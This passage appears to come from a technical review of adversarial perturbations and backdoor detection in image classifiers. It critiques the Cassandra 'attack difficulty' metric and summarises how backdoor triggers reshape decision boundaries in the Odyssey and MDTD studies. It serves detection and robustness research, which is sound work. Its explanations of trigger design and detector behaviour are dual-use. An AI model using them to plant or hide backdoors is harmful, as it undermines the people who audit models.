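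A class can be easy to leave but hard to reach. Inputs in class A need an average perturbation of only 1.5 to leave it by the shortest route, compared with 2.91 for class B. But moving inputs from the other classes into A takes an average of 2.75, more than moving them into B (1.66) or C (2.46).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines similar averages for the probability that a targeted attack is possible. One covers a single pair of classes, another covers a single target and all starting classes, and a third covers all pairs. These averages weight every class equally, so they do not depend on how common each class is.

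The full table of source and target classes has 90 entries for CIFAR-10 and 999,000 for ImageNet, so researchers usually test only a few pairs. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports that an attack's success on ImageNet varied between randomly chosen pairs. Making the classifier mistake one kind of dog for another was easier than making it mistake perfume for a padlock.

The energy between two classes can also mean the size of a single perturbation that moves every input of the starting class. In the example, the shortest vector that moves both inputs of A into B is (2, 0), of length 2, whereas separate perturbations average 1.5. The 2020 version of *Cassandra*, by Zhang, Mian and colleagues, defines the energy as the amount of perturbation needed to move all samples of one class to another, but the 2021 journal version defines it as the smallest perturbation that moves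 a single sample.

*Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that a shared perturbation can move images from one starting class to a chosen class without changing how the network classifies most other inputs. In one test on road signs, a single vector sent every image of the starting class to the chosen class, but only 1.1% of the other images on one network and 1.6% on another. On CIFAR-10, the success rate for the starting class averaged about 80%.

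### Which classes lie near an image

Paiton and colleagues' search for the boundary in fifty perpendicular directions also shows which classes surround an image, because each direction leads to a particular wrong class. They measured how evenly the directions were spread over the wrong classes by computing the entropy of the class labels, which is 0 if every direction leads to the same class and highest if all nine wrong classes are equally common.

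For the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The largest rise was for deer, from 1.41 to 1.98. Cars had the lowest entropy both before (1.01) and after (1.26). Entropy fell for birds (1.72 to 1.59) and ships (1.74 to 1.39). Most images therefore had a wider mix of classes nearby after adversarial training, although the boundary was further away.

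The effect was weaker in the larger WideResNet, where the entropy rose for only six classes. The average rise was 0.07, compared with 0.18 for the ResNet-50. For cats, the entropy rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in the ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the WideResNet. Each figure comes from ten images and one training run per network, so the results for single classes are uncertain.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that after adversarial training, the classes near an image have less to do with its meaning. The perturbations, however, seemed to become more meaningful. For example, when the adversarially trained network mistook perturbed ships for cars, the perturbations had added shapes that looked like wheels.

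These counts do not give targeted distances, because the search accepted any wrong class. A class that did not appear in any of the fifty directions may still be close to the image in another direction.

### Sending every class to one target

A targeted universal perturbation is a single vector v that moves inputs from every other class into a chosen class t. Its norm must stay within a limit, and k̂(x + v) = t must hold for at least a set share of these inputs. *Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020) builds such vectors by adapting the image-by-image algorithm for untargeted perturbations. For each image, the adapted version adds the smallest step towards the boundary of class t instead of the step to the nearest boundary.

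Any vector that moves an input from another class into the target class t also changes that input's class. So, on the same inputs and at the same success rate, the smallest targeted perturbation is at least as large as the smallest untargeted one. It is usually larger because an untargeted perturbation can use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach and can send different inputs to different classes.

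In the three-class example with six inputs, a perturbation must have a length of at least 2.66 to send all four inputs from the other classes to B. The minimum is 3.15 for C and 5.39 for A. An untargeted perturbation needs a length of 2.66 to fool any four of the six inputs, the same as for target B.

Published measurements usually fix the energy and compare success rates. The table below gives results for ImageNet networks with an L∞ limit of 10 on a 0 to 255 scale. The first three rows come from *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023), and their targeted figures average over eight target classes. The other rows come from Zhang, Benz and colleagues, who targeted the class "sea lion".

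| Network | Untargeted: changed class | Targeted: changed class | Targeted: reached target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 (Weng) | 97.3% | 93.4% | 77.9% |
| VGG-19 (Weng) | 96.3% | 93.1% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-50 (Weng) | 94.8% | 86.7% | 77.0% |
| AlexNet (Zhang, Benz) | 96.2% | 90.5% | 49.6% |
| GoogLeNet (Zhang, Benz) | 88.9% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| VGG-16 (Zhang, Benz) | 94.3% | 93.6% | 82.9% |
| VGG-19 (Zhang, Benz) | 95.0% | 92.5% | 75.6% |
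| ResNet-152 (Zhang, Benz) | 90.1% | 80.5% | 70.2% |

At equal energy, the targeted perturbations produced the chosen class less often than the untargeted ones fooled the classifier, by 11 to 47 percentage points. Targeted perturbations would therefore need more energy to match the untargeted success rate, but these experiments do not show how much more.

The gap also depends on how well each search for perturbations worked. The untargeted column for Weng and colleagues' networks shows results from the best of the six error measures they tried. Another of the six used the margin between logits, as did the measure for their targeted results in the table. On VGG-16, untargeted perturbations computed with this margin-based measure changed the class of only 88.8% of images, fewer than the 93.4% for targeted perturbations. Since the best possible untargeted perturbation cannot do worse than a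 targeted one, the 88.8% reflects a poor search rather than a resistant network.

Success rates also vary with the target class, so a result for one class can be a poor guide to the others. In one of Zhang, Benz and colleagues' tests on VGG-19, the perturbations moved an average of 64.5% of images into the target class, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across eight target classes. The share of images that changed class at all varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) reports success rates of 74.7% for "hen" and 76.8% for "soccer ball", but an average of 66.6% over ten randomly chosen classes.

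### Counting successes

The success rate of a perturbation aimed at t should be the share of inputs that it moves from another class to t:

S_t = (inputs with k̂(x) ≠ t and k̂(x + v) = t) / (inputs with k̂(x) ≠ t).

The success rate for a target class t must exclude inputs that the network already assigns to t. Suppose a network has five classes and assigns 200 of 1,000 images to each. If the rate includes all 1,000 images, a zero perturbation scores 20%. A perturbation that moves half of the other 800 images to t and keeps the original 200 there scores 60% instead of 50%.

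The error shrinks as the number of classes grows. Zhang, Benz and colleagues count over all images, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes this changes the rate by about 0.1 percentage points at most. Weng and colleagues leave out images that belong to the target class, but their count can still include images of other classes that the network misclassifies as t before perturbation. Selecting images by predicted class, as in the formula above, avoids this.

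An input can also leave its own class without reaching the target class t. Suppose that, of 100 inputs outside t, 60 move to t, 30 move to another wrong class and 10 keep their original class. The fooling rate is 90%, but the targeted success rate is 60%.

The difference can be far larger on a network the perturbation was not made for, as with the sea lion perturbations in the previous section. Weng and colleagues' targeted perturbations for VGG-19 changed GoogLeNet's classification of about 36% of images but moved only 0.25% to the target class. The attack therefore looks either moderately successful or almost a complete failure, depending on which rate is used. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) reports both rates for targeted attacks, the fooling rate to judge how universal a perturbation is and the targeted rate to judge whether it produces the chosen class.

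### The two counts in *Cassandra*

The 2021 journal version of *Cassandra* mixes up these two counts. Zhang, Mian and colleagues want to find a backdoor's target class by measuring how hard it is to attack each class. Their algorithm uses the fast gradient sign method to compute a perturbation with class c as the target. But the equation for its success rate takes only the inputs that belong to c and counts how many of them leave:

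S(c) = (inputs of class c whose predicted class changes) / (inputs of class c).

For a perturbation aimed at c, this is nearly the opposite of success. Suppose each of five classes has 100 images, all classified correctly. A perturbation aimed at class c moves 380 of the 400 other images to c and leaves the 100 images of c classified as c. The targeted success rate is 95%, but the equation gives 0% because no image of class c has left it. The perturbation's energy then can't be divided by the equation's rate, which is zero.

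The equation would make sense if c were the starting class, but it would then measure how easily inputs leave c. The algorithm is meant to measure how easily inputs reach c. The two measures can rank classes differently. In the three-class example, A is tied with C as the easiest class to leave but is the hardest to reach.

In the 2020 version, Zhang, Mian and colleagues define success as the share of images whose prediction changes to the target label, which matches the algorithm. The journal's equation may therefore be a mistake in the write-up rather than in the experiments. However, the journal's algorithm divides by the "fooling rate", a term that normally covers any change of class, so it is unclear which count produced the published results. Even with the 2020 definition, it is unclear whether the total includes images that already belong to the target class. This matters for *Cassandra*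 because the networks in NIST-Round0, one of its test collections, have only five classes.

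## Attack difficulty as energy divided by success rate

Two perturbations with the same energy can fool very different shares of inputs, so energy alone does not show how hard a model is to attack. Zhang and colleagues combine energy and success in one number, which they call attack difficulty:

γ = E/S.

Attack difficulty is γ = E/S, where E is the L1 norm of the perturbation. S is the fooling rate for a universal perturbation and the attack success rate for a targeted one (with the counting problems described in the previous section). A perturbation with an energy of 40 that fools 40% of inputs gives γ = 40/0.4 = 100. A low γ means the model is easy to attack.

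The energy is divided by the success rate because the search for a universal perturbation doesn't fix either in advance. In the 2020 version of *Cassandra*, the search stops once the perturbation fools at least 80% of the images or after a maximum number of iterations. The final fooling rate can be well above 80%, or below it if the iterations run out, so the energies found for two models can correspond to different fooling rates. The 2021 version argues that only the norm and the fooling rate together can describe a model's robustness.

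In the CaffeNet experiment from the section on universal perturbations, a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 fooled about 85% of images, while random vectors of the same norm fooled 10%. With the L2 norm as E, γ is about 2,350 for the universal perturbation and 20,000 for the random vectors. Both values come from the same network, so γ depends on the perturbation as well as the model.

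γ can rank models differently from both energy and success rate only when both quantities vary. If every search stopped at exactly 80% success, γ would be 1.25 times the energy for every model, so the ranking would be the same as ranking by energy. With equal energy for every perturbation, γ would rank models by success rate alone.

### Extrapolating from one point

The 2020 version describes γ as the energy needed for "an average unit fooling rate". On a graph of success rate against energy, γ is the energy at which a straight line from the origin through the measured point reaches 100%. This extrapolation is correct if the success rate grows in proportion to energy.

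A perturbation with energy 90 that fools 90% of inputs and one with energy 40 that fools 40% have the same ratio of energy to success rate, γ = 100, but they may come from very different models. Given only these measurements, an energy of 40 could fool anywhere from none to 90% of inputs on the first model, and an energy of 90 could fool anywhere from 40% to all of them on the second.

### Attack difficulty and average distance

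Zhang and colleagues claim in the journal version that γ is a proxy for the average distance between clean inputs and the decision boundary. To test this, suppose the perturbation's direction is fixed and only its length changes. Each input then has a crossing distance, the length at which its predicted class changes, and we assume the class does not change back. S is the share of inputs whose crossing distance is at most E.

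If the crossing distances are spread evenly between 0 and M, a perturbation of energy E fools a fraction E/M of the inputs. The attack difficulty γ is then E/(E/M) = M at every energy up to M. This is the best case for the claim, because γ doesn't depend on where the search stops and is always twice the mean distance of M/2.

Other distributions do not behave this way. The table compares an even spread from 0 to 10 with two alternatives.

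| Crossing distances | Mean | γ at E = 1 | γ at E = 5 | γ at E = 10 | γ at E = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Half at 1, half at 10 | 5.5 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All at 5 | 5 | undefined | 5 | 10 | 20 |

When half the inputs need energy 1 to cross the decision boundary and half need energy 10, γ is 2 at energy 1. It climbs to almost 20 just below energy 10, because the extra energy pushes no more inputs across, and drops to 10 when the second half cross. The mean energy needed to cross is 5.5 regardless of the attack energy. From energy 10 upwards, γ equals the energy for all three models, because every input has crossed.

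One measurement of γ sets a lower limit on the mean crossing distance. The perturbation fails to fool a share 1 − S of the inputs, and these have crossing distances above E, so the mean is at least E(1 − S). With E = 80 and S = 0.8, γ is 100 and the mean is at least 16. The remaining 20% of inputs could lie at any distance beyond 80, so the mean has no upper limit.

These are also distances along a shared direction, which is rarely the shortest route to the boundary for any one input. The CaffeNet figures imply that a typical image is at an L2 distance of about 52 from the boundary, so the γ of 2,350 is about 45 times as large. γ could still rank models correctly if this factor were similar for all of them, but the factor depends on how closely the boundaries near different inputs align in orientation.

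The claim is therefore true only under conditions that nobody has checked for these networks. *Cassandra* does not depend on the claim, because its detector only requires γ to differ between clean and backdoored models.

### The stopping point in real networks

The same dependence appears in published measurements. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports the share of test images that an attack could get misclassified within L∞ limits of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, for five small CIFAR-10 networks that were trained differently. The attack perturbed each image separately, but dividing the limit by this share gives the equivalent of γ, in units of 1/255.

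| Training | γ at 1/255 | γ at 4/255 | γ at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.7 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Adversarial training | 2.6 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| Robust loss | 2.3 | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 1.9 | 5.4 | 8.8 |

The adversarially trained network is the hardest to attack at 1/255, but only the third hardest at 4/255 and the fourth at 8/255. Comparing networks at different limits is even less reliable. The ordinary network is the weakest of the five, but its γ of 8.0 at 8/255 would make it appear stronger than the network trained with a robust loss, which has a γ of 7.0 at 4/255 and is the hardest to attack at both larger limits. Some of the images counted were misclassified without any perturbation, which lowers γ, most of all at the smallest limit.

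A stopping threshold such as 80% prevents the most extreme of these mismatches, but smaller ones can remain because a search moves in steps and can overshoot the threshold by different amounts on different models.

Searches also differ in where they start. *Cassandra*'s search starts from zero and adds energy until enough images change class. The evolutionary search in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) starts with a large perturbation that already works and shrinks it. Over 64 generations, the norm fell from about 110 to about 40 while the misclassification rate stayed high. If the rate was roughly constant, γ fell by almost two thirds although the network had not changed. Every value of γ therefore depends partly on how long and how well someone searched.

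The ratio γ = E/S is unstable at low success rates and undefined at S = 0. If a perturbation fools 2% of all inputs, the expected number of fooled images in a sample of 500 is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3, so γ can be off by a third by chance. At a success rate of 80%, the same sample size gives an error of about 2%. Zhang and colleagues mention the reciprocal, S/E, as attack efficiency. It is zero when S is zero, which makes it easier to use for perturbations that fail.

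### Norm, image size and pixel scale

Zhang and colleagues limit each perturbation in L∞ or L2 but measure its energy in L1, which their search does not try to keep small. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it changes a single value and about 55 if it changes all 3,072 values equally. Two perturbations that reach the same L2 limit and fool the same share of images can therefore differ in γ by a factor of up to about 55.

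An attack designed for L1 needs very little L1 energy. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran such an attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, with a separate perturbation for each image and an L1 limit of 4. The attack fooled the network on 96.0% of the images it had classified correctly. An L1 norm of 4 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values would change each value by only a third of a brightness step.

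They then repeated the attack with a cap of 16/255 on the change to any single value, and it still fooled 92.7% of the images. With the limit of 4 as the energy, γ rose only from 4.16 to 4.32, but the perturbations' median peak fell by 80% and their effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², rose by 146%. Effective support is roughly the number of values that carry the perturbation. It is 27 for the first section's white 3-by-3 patch on a black corner and 3,072 for the noise that shifts every value equally.

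The capped perturbations were still flatter when Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image with the capped perturbation's actual L1 norm as its limit, so lower energy alone does not explain the difference in shape. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, attacks with caps of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of their original success. Results varied more for adversarially trained networks. An L1-based γ can therefore be nearly the same for a few large changes and for many small ones.

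The choice of norm can also reverse a ranking of models. *Adversarial Frontiers* ranks 20 CIFAR-10 defences by the area under their robustness curves. One defence trained against L∞ perturbations ranks first in L∞ but fourteenth in L1, while one trained against L1 perturbations ranks first in L1 but sixteenth in L∞. Measuring energy in L1 therefore favours some kinds of training over others.

γ grows with image size because the L1 norm does. Suppose a perturbation changes every value by 10/255 and fools 80% of images. Its γ is about 151 on CIFAR-10, 602 on colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, and 7,379 on colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, although the change to each pixel is the same. Dividing γ by the number of values gives about 0.049 in all three cases.

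Real datasets show the same growth, though less regular. Risse and colleagues measured the distance between the closest two images of different classes. This distance is 0.27 in L∞ for both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels, but in L1 it is 131 for CIFAR-10 and 369 for Tiny ImageNet.

Like the L1 norm, γ depends on the brightness scale, because its formula does not divide by the norm of the image. The journal version of *Cassandra* also gives the formula for average robustness, which avoids this problem by dividing by that norm. Values of γ are comparable only between models that take images of the same size on the same scale.

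### Other measures of robustness

Four other measures summarise the same information in different ways. To compare them, take two models that classify all their inputs correctly at first. In the clustered model, half the inputs have a crossing distance of 1 and half have 10. In the even model, the crossing distances are spread evenly from 0 to 11.

| Measure | Question it answers | Clustered model | Even model |
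| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ, once at least 80% are fooled | How much energy was spent per unit of success? | 10 | 11 |
| Mean distance | How far is the boundary on average? | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Least energy that fools 50% | What does it cost to fool half the inputs? | 1 | 5.5 |
| Least energy that fools 80% | What does it cost to fool most inputs? | 10 | 8.8 |
| Accuracy at energy 1 | What survives a small perturbation? | 50% | 91% |
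| Accuracy at energy 9 | What survives a large perturbation? | 50% | 18% |

The even model has a higher attack difficulty than the clustered model, although fooling 80% of its inputs takes less energy. On the clustered model, the search must reach energy 10, which fools all the inputs at once. Dividing by 1 instead of 0.8 then lowers the clustered model's attack difficulty because of the extra 20% of inputs, which the attack did not need to fool.

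**Mean distance** does not depend on a stopping point. It measures how close the boundary is to each input, but not whether one perturbation can fool many inputs, since each input has its own minimal perturbation. It also gives great weight to inputs that are already safe. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a related average, the mean distance that randomized smoothing can guarantee. A useless classifier that always gives the same answer can score arbitrarily high on this measure, because no perturbation changes its output and sampling more noisy copies of each input keeps raising the guarantee.

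Their example compares such a classifier with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input, on a task with two equally common classes. With 50 noisy copies per input, the useless classifier scores higher, at 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 copies it scores lower, at 0.750 to 0.756, and with 200 it scores higher again, at 0.913 to 0.909. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of the base model's accuracy on noisy inputs instead.

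**The least energy at a fixed success rate** is a useful measure for an attacker or defender who knows how many inputs matter. When each input has its own perturbation and the rate is 50%, this energy is the median distance to the boundary. For universal perturbations, finding it requires a search that lowers the energy while maintaining the fooling rate, as the evolutionary method does. The result depends on the chosen rate, as the 50% and 80% rows of the table show.

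**Accuracy at a fixed energy** is the most common measure, partly because it requires only one attack per model. Work on universal perturbations usually reports its counterpart, the fooling rate. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* and *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, both from 2025, measure it at an L∞ limit of 10/255. The weakness of both measures is that the result depends on the chosen limit. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results for only one limit.

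*Adversarial Frontiers* repeated the AutoAttack rankings of 20 CIFAR-10 defences at other limits on perturbation size, and 17 of the defences moved by at least five places in L2. AutoAttack is the standard set of attacks behind RobustBench. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) note that results are hard to compare across papers because some report success at a fixed limit and others report the median perturbation size.

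The full curve of success against energy contains the other measures, including the accuracy at any energy, the energy needed for any success rate, and γ at every point. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting such curves so that an analysis would not depend on one threshold. Risse and colleagues later proved that no finite list of thresholds can replace the curve. For any two lists with no threshold in common, they construct a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier makes fewer errors at every threshold on the first list and the other makes fewer at every threshold on the second.

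Curves are harder to rank than single numbers, so recent proposals summarise each curve by the area under it. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) uses the area under the accuracy curve for L∞ limits from 0.05 to 0.35. Cinà and colleagues warn that this area depends on a model's accuracy without any attack, so it does not fairly compare models that differ in that accuracy. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for systems that control simulated robots, normalises the area to allow for differences in performance without an attack.

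*Adversarial Frontiers* compares each defence with a hypothetical best one. For each image, the hypothetical defence is assigned the largest distance to the decision boundary that any model in the collection achieves, and these distances determine its curve. The Defense Optimality Index is the area under a real model's curve divided by the area under the hypothetical defence's curve. The index doesn't require choosing an energy, but it depends on which models are in the collection.

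It also brings back the problem with averages. All models in a collection share the same ideal curve, and the area under a model's own curve is its mean distance, so the index ranks models exactly as their mean distances do. It would not distinguish the clustered model from the even one. *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that an area does not show whether a defence is stronger against small or large perturbations, and advises users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose.

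For a universal perturbation, a curve requires a new search at each energy limit, because the best direction at a low energy may not be the best at a high one. Testing a thousand models at ten limits would take ten thousand searches. It takes less computation to run one search per model, with the same limit for every model, and report the energy and the fooling rate separately. This requires no more computation than γ and keeps the information that the division removes.

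## How a backdoor changes the boundary

Zhang and colleagues expect a backdoored model to take less energy to fool than a clean one, even for a tester who does not know the trigger. Part of their argument follows from the definition of a trigger, and the rest depends on how trained networks behave. Measurements on more than 3,000 models only partly support their expectation. Some backdoors bring the boundary closer to clean images on average, while others push it slightly away. Images that carry the trigger usually lie farther from the boundary than clean ones.

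### From a trigger to a cheap perturbation

The argument has four premises:

1. One trigger sends nearly every clean input to the target class.
2. The trigger is therefore a targeted universal perturbation, so the least energy that sends the same share of inputs to the target class is at most the trigger's size.
3. A clean model needs more energy than this to send as many inputs to any one class.
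4. A tester who does not know the trigger can still find a perturbation about as cheap as the trigger.

If all four hold, a tester can look for the smallest perturbation towards each class, and an unusually small one exposes both the backdoor and its target. Neural Cleanse, a detection method from 2019, uses this idea. According to Edraki and colleagues, it computes the smallest change that moves any input to a given class, repeats this for every class, and flags a class as suspect if its change is much smaller than the others.

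Whether one trigger sends nearly every input to one class depends on how the attacker relabels the poisoned images. In a many-to-one backdoor, every triggered image gets the same label. In a many-to-many backdoor, each true class has its own target, so the same trigger might make the classifier label cats as dogs and dogs as ships. This trigger still changes almost every prediction, so its size is an upper bound on the energy needed for an untargeted universal perturbation. It gives no such bound for sending all inputs to one class, because no class receives most of them. If the backdoor works only on images of one class, the bound applies only to that class.

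The size of the trigger also affects how reliably it works. Edraki and colleagues found that larger patches raised the attack success rate of many-to-one backdoors but lowered it for many-to-many ones. They placed the patches at random positions, so larger ones hid more of the object, which a many-to-many backdoor has to recognise to choose the right target. An attacker with a many-to-one backdoor therefore has a reason to enlarge the trigger, and doing so also raises the upper limit on the energy.

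If a trigger adds the same vector to every image, it is itself a universal perturbation, so its size limits the energy needed to fool the classifier, and no experiment is needed to show this. A white square replaces pixels, but adding 1 to each pixel value in the square and clipping the results at 1 produces the same image. Color filters and slight warps change each image by a different vector, so there may be no single perturbation that reproduces their effect, and their size doesn't strictly limit the energy of a universal perturbation.

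### A separate limit in each norm

In every norm, the trigger's size is an upper limit on the perturbation needed to fool the backdoored classifier, but the limit is much tighter in some norms than in others. On a CIFAR-10 image, the white 3-by-3 square limits L0 and L1 to 27, which is 0.9% of their largest possible value. It limits L2 to 5.20, which is 9.4% of its largest possible value. The L∞ limit is 1, which no perturbation can exceed even without a backdoor.

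The limit exposes a backdoor only if it is also lower than the size needed to fool a clean model in the same norm. Suppose a universal perturbation that changes every value by 10/255 makes a clean CIFAR-10 model misclassify most images. The perturbation's L2 norm is about 2.17, so a limit of 5.20 for a backdoored model does not show that the backdoored model is easier to fool. The perturbation's L1 norm is about 120, more than four times that of the square. But it may not be the smallest perturbation in L1 that fools the clean model, so even this comparison does not prove that the clean model is harder to fool.

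The square also puts an upper bound on how hard the model is to fool. If it works on 97% of inputs, a perfect search would find a perturbation with γ of at most 27/0.97, or about 27.8. A search that allows each value to change by only 10/255 cannot produce a white square on a dark background. The limits on *Cassandra*'s search may therefore cause it to miss the trigger that lets a small L1 perturbation fool the model.

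A trigger's size is almost no guide to how far a single input is from the nearest boundary. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, SuperDeepFool's median perturbation had about one fifty-eighth of the square trigger's L2 norm, and the attack that Shirian and colleagues ran fooled nearly all images with less than a sixth of the trigger's L1 norm. An attacker could therefore plant a backdoor without moving the boundary closer to the typical clean image.

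The premises about clean models and the tester's search are empirical and may not hold. A clean model can also have low-energy universal perturbations, and a search can miss one that exists.

### Average margins in Odyssey

Edraki and colleagues compared clean and backdoored models in Odyssey, their collection of 3,460. It includes more than 1,000 models each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The triggers are 47 patches, most covering 1% to 3% of the image, and four colour filters. The researchers also examined NIST-Round0, a collection from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

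They ran DeepFool on each model's validation images and called the average L2 norm of the perturbations the margin. The table gives their results, with the change from the clean models in brackets. "Mixed" backdoors combine both kinds of relabelling and leave some classes alone.

| Collection | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST-Round0 | 5.73 | 3.44 (−40%) | – | – |
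| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.846 (−20%) | 0.896 (−16%) | 0.883 (−17%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 (−2.7%) | 0.974 (+6.1%) | 0.973 (+6.0%) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 (−9.6%) | 0.285 (+5.7%) | 0.270 (+0.3%) |

Many-to-one backdoors reduced the average margin in all four collections, though by very different amounts. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, many-to-many backdoors increased the average margin by about 6%. Mixed backdoors increased it by a similar amount on CIFAR-10 but hardly changed it on Fashion-MNIST.

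The researchers attribute the decrease to the many-to-one backdoor having to extend the target class into areas that belong to other classes. In a three-dimensional plot of one such model's logits, the clean images of the target class are spread over a larger space, which fits this explanation. The researchers suggest that the increases occur because triggered images with many different labels act as difficult training examples, forcing the network to separate the classes more widely. In the 2020 version, Edraki and colleagues described this effect as a form of regularisation, a restraint on how complicated the boundary can become.

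Neither version explains why the same relabelling reduced the margin on MNIST. The 2020 version mentions adding background noise to the input images as a regulariser for the backdoored models. If the clean models were trained without this noise, some of the margin increase on the other two datasets may come from the noise rather than the backdoor.

The small changes are hard to interpret because DeepFool's error varies between networks. A 2.7% difference between two groups of models could arise because DeepFool works better on one group than the other. This variation in error is less likely to account for the 40% drop in NIST-Round0.

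A larger average margin is consistent with the argument about low-energy universal perturbations. The average margin is based on the shortest path from each image to the decision boundary, and these paths can point in different directions. A backdoor could move the boundary farther from the images on average while making these directions more similar, so that one perturbation works on more images.

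### A direction shared by many images

Edraki and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing the directions of the perturbations. They ran DeepFool on 600 images per class for the CIFAR-10 models and 300 per class for the Fashion-MNIST models, then computed the singular values of the resulting perturbations, as in the earlier study of universal perturbations on CaffeNet.

The first few singular values followed a similar pattern in clean and backdoored models, but later ones fell faster in the backdoored models, relative to the largest one. The researchers conclude that a backdoor creates a dominant direction that leads many images towards the boundary.

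The evidence is clearer for many-to-many than for many-to-one backdoors. Compared with clean models, the first 100 directions accounted for 3% more of the total in models with many-to-many relabelling, but 2% less in those with many-to-one relabelling. In many-to-one models, the leading direction stands out more from the ones that follow, while the perturbations as a whole are spread slightly more widely. The researchers take the lower share as a sign that the boundary bends more.

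They also treat each perturbation as perpendicular to the boundary, which DeepFool does not ensure, so the singular values may not describe the directions the boundary faces.

A more direct test is to move images along the shared direction and count the errors. Edraki and colleagues took 40 images per class, scaled each of their DeepFool steps to length 1, added the steps together, and rescaled the sum to a fixed L2 length. They repeated this until the resulting vector fooled the model on half of these images or they reached ten rounds. Then they added the vector to the remaining validation images.

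At a length of 10, the perturbation caused errors on at least half of these images for 97.6% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and almost none of the clean ones. At length 5, it did so for only 30% of the backdoored models. At length 15, it did so for 80% of the backdoored models and, judging by the reported precision, more than half of the clean ones. The two groups therefore differed clearly only within a limited range of energies.

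Surprisingly, a longer vector worked on fewer backdoored models. The search stops as soon as half the sample is misclassified, so a longer vector may end it before the direction is accurate.

These results support both empirical premises for the CIFAR-10 models in Odyssey, since a search without the trigger found perturbations that worked much better on backdoored models than on clean ones. However, the search accepted any wrong class, so the results do not show that it found the trigger's direction or the target class. The difference was smaller in models trained with added noise or adversarial examples, which Edraki and colleagues attribute to how such training changes the boundary's shape.

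### Triggered images lie farther from the boundary

Adding the trigger moves an image across the boundary into the target class. Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023), whose paper *MDTD* presents a method for detecting triggered inputs, found that such an image usually ends up well beyond the boundary.

They took 200 clean and 200 triggered images for each combination of five datasets and six triggers, added Gaussian noise to them, and estimated how far each image could move before its predicted class changed. This distance approximates the one guaranteed by randomized smoothing. The table gives the average distances. GTSRB contains traffic signs, SVHN house numbers, and Flower102 photographs of flowers.

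| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | SVHN | Flower102 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean images) | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.308 | 0.255 | 0.038 |
| White square | 0.657 | 0.875 | 0.663 | 0.727 | 0.189 |
| "Hello Kitty" picture, blended in | 0.103 | 0.308 | 0.749 | 0.651 | 0.634 |
| Coffee mug | 0.880 | 0.893 | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.875 |
| Multicoloured square | 0.759 | 0.893 | 0.857 | 0.879 | 0.893 |
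| Watermark | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.499 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
| "Invisible" pattern | 0.596 | 0.648 | 0.239 | 0.893 | 0.269 |

Triggered images had the larger average distance in 29 of the 30 cases. The exception was the invisible pattern on traffic signs, which averaged 0.239 compared with 0.308 for clean images. Seven of the averages are exactly 0.893, with almost no variation between images. This is probably the highest value the estimate could reach, so the true distances may be larger. Each trigger had its own model, but the table has only one row of clean averages, so it is unclear which model produced them.

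The result makes sense given how the attacker trains the network. The poisoned images share a trigger and a label but differ in everything else, so the network learns to output the target class whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows. Random noise changes the rest of the image while leaving the trigger recognisable.

A small perturbation can be enough to misclassify clean images even when triggered images lie far from the boundary. Suppose a trigger has an L2 length of 5.2 and a clean image reaches the boundary after moving 1 along it. Adding the full trigger moves the image another 4.2 past the boundary, although the boundary may be closer in another direction. If removing the trigger restores the original class, the triggered image cannot lie more than 5.2 from the boundary.

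Rajabi and colleagues use an input's distance to the decision boundary to decide whether it carries a trigger. They estimate the distance with the fast gradient sign method, an iterated version of it, or an attack that uses only the model's outputs. They run the same attack on 500 clean images and compute the mean and standard deviation of the distances. They classify an input as triggered if its distance differs from this mean by more than a chosen number of standard deviations.

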